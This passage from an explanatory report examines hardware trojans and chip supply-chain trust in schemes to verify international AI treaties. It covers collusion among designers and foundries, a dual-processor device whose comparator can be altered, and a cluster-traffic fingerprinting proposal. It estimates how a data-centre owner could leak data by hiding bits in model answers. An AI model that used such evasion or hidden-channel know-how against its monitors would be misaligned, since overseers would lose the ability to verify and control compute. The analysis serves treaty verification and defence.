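|---|---|
| Designer, integrator and manufacturer | 10 |
| Designer and integrator | 8 |
| Integrator and manufacturer | 6 |

Severity falls most when the designer is not colluding, because the designer knows the chip's inner workings and can pick a trigger that almost never occurs by accident. The manufacturer has to add hardware to a finished layout, which inspectors are more likely to notice. Rekhi and colleagues place the integrator between the two. They also argue that more colluders could insert more trojans, making it more likely that at least one would escape detection.

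The scores rank the groups but don't measure the gaps between them, so they don't show that losing the designer matters exactly twice as much as losing the manufacturer. They also aren't probabilities, so a score of 8 doesn't mean that an attack succeeds 80% of the time. Rekhi and colleagues let analysts build their own scales around whatever they care about, such as the time an attack takes or its chance of success. The scores come from reasoning about each party's knowledge and access, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

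Other researchers think a foundry could insert a trojan without help. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* describes swapping cells for lookalikes, which adds no hardware. That weakens NIST's main reason for ranking the manufacturer below the designer, although the manufacturer would still know less about the design than the designer.

Both sides accept that a foundry could add trojans to a chip's finished layout, and they disagree mainly about how hard this would be. Rekhi and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which researchers added trojans this way. The possibility of such an attack is enough to make the foundry a cut set of its own.

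When the aim is to steal a chip's design rather than alter it, the white paper rates the manufacturer as a strong adversary even when it acts alone, because a foundry sees designs from customers all over the world. That experience might also help a foundry engineer recognise which part of a layout was worth altering. If so, the gap between designer and foundry would be smaller for TSMC, which makes chips for hundreds of customers, than for a small fab.

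### Chips that rival states would both have to trust

The counting problem is hardest in proposals for AI treaties. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of powerful models, each would want proof that the other was complying, without having to reveal its own models.

Under one proposal, data centres would log what their chips do, and inspectors would repeat a sample of that work and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that the inspectors would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which they call "a tall order". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also lists re-running work on mutually trusted hardware, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme that combines a mutually verified data centre with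 special-purpose monitoring hardware.

Neither Nvidia's nor Huawei's current clusters would meet this requirement, because each company's government could pressure it. Both governments could trust a chip only if neither could compromise its supply chain alone.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that hardware security research often assumes a dishonest manufacturer but an honest designer. Inspectors can then compare the chip with its design. If the designer is also a suspect, inspectors would have to show that the design contains no backdoor. They would also need to replace the designer's signing keys, obtain reference values for the firmware from another source, and check that the chip is no faster than its designer claims. If chips failed these checks, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

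The two sides could each supply their own chip instead of agreeing on one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a small security processor that would sit beside an AI chip and enforce agreed rules. In one version, two blocs of countries each design and make their own processor to the same specification. Everything passes through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Either bloc's processor would block a backdoor in the other's, so a country outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they did not collude.

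Breaking the rules unnoticed would now require a cut set of two blocs instead of one. However, an attacker could alter the part that compares the two processors without touching either processor. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) identifies the same weakness in safety systems that vote among several signals. Aarne and Petrie accept that both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the comparison, and suggest nesting enclosures made by different blocs.

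The design is weaker against sabotage, because a device that locks whenever the outputs differ lets either bloc disable it by making its own processor give a wrong answer. An attacker needs both blocs to cheat but only one to stop the machine, which is again the difference between 0.01% and 1.99%.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to monitor the cables between a data centre and the outside world without a processor that both the data centre's owner and the inspectors must trust. A device calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of the traffic and sends only that fingerprint to the inspectors. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the owner can check that no secrets are leaving with the fingerprints. The inspectors can later demand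 the original data behind any fingerprint and examine it in a secure facility.

Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can use them to hide a message. Each side has to trust the physics of the splitter, but not a processor made by the other. The proposal is still a design that needs testing on real hardware.

It also has a large remaining leak. The owner could hide data in small variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity could send out about 40 megabits a second in this way, at 0.1 bits per token:

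200,000 GPUs × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leak in under three days. This is a worst case in which the owner controls every answer. Making the model's calculations exactly repeatable would reduce the leak.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, takes the strictest position on suppliers. It treats any processor as untrusted unless the side relying on it made and assembled that processor at home. It also questions whether commercial vendors could resist their own governments. To make this practical, the draft assigns the security-critical jobs to very simple devices, which a country could build without a leading-edge fab. Baker and colleagues suggest running the same computation on devices from different suppliers, which would expose a backdoor in one of the devices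 unless the suppliers had coordinated.

Inspecting how chips are made might eventually reduce the need for such duplication. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to check chips from design to fabrication and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most important chips, and neutral authorities to carry them out. Such an authority would be another point of trust, though compromising it would be most useful to an attacker who had also compromised a manufacturer.

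Having so few suppliers makes chips hard to trust, but it would also make a treaty easier to enforce by making chips easier to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation because so few fabs, packaging plants and memory makers exist. As a last resort, governments could halt production at those sites. Tracking would show where each chip went, but not whether someone had altered it at the fab.
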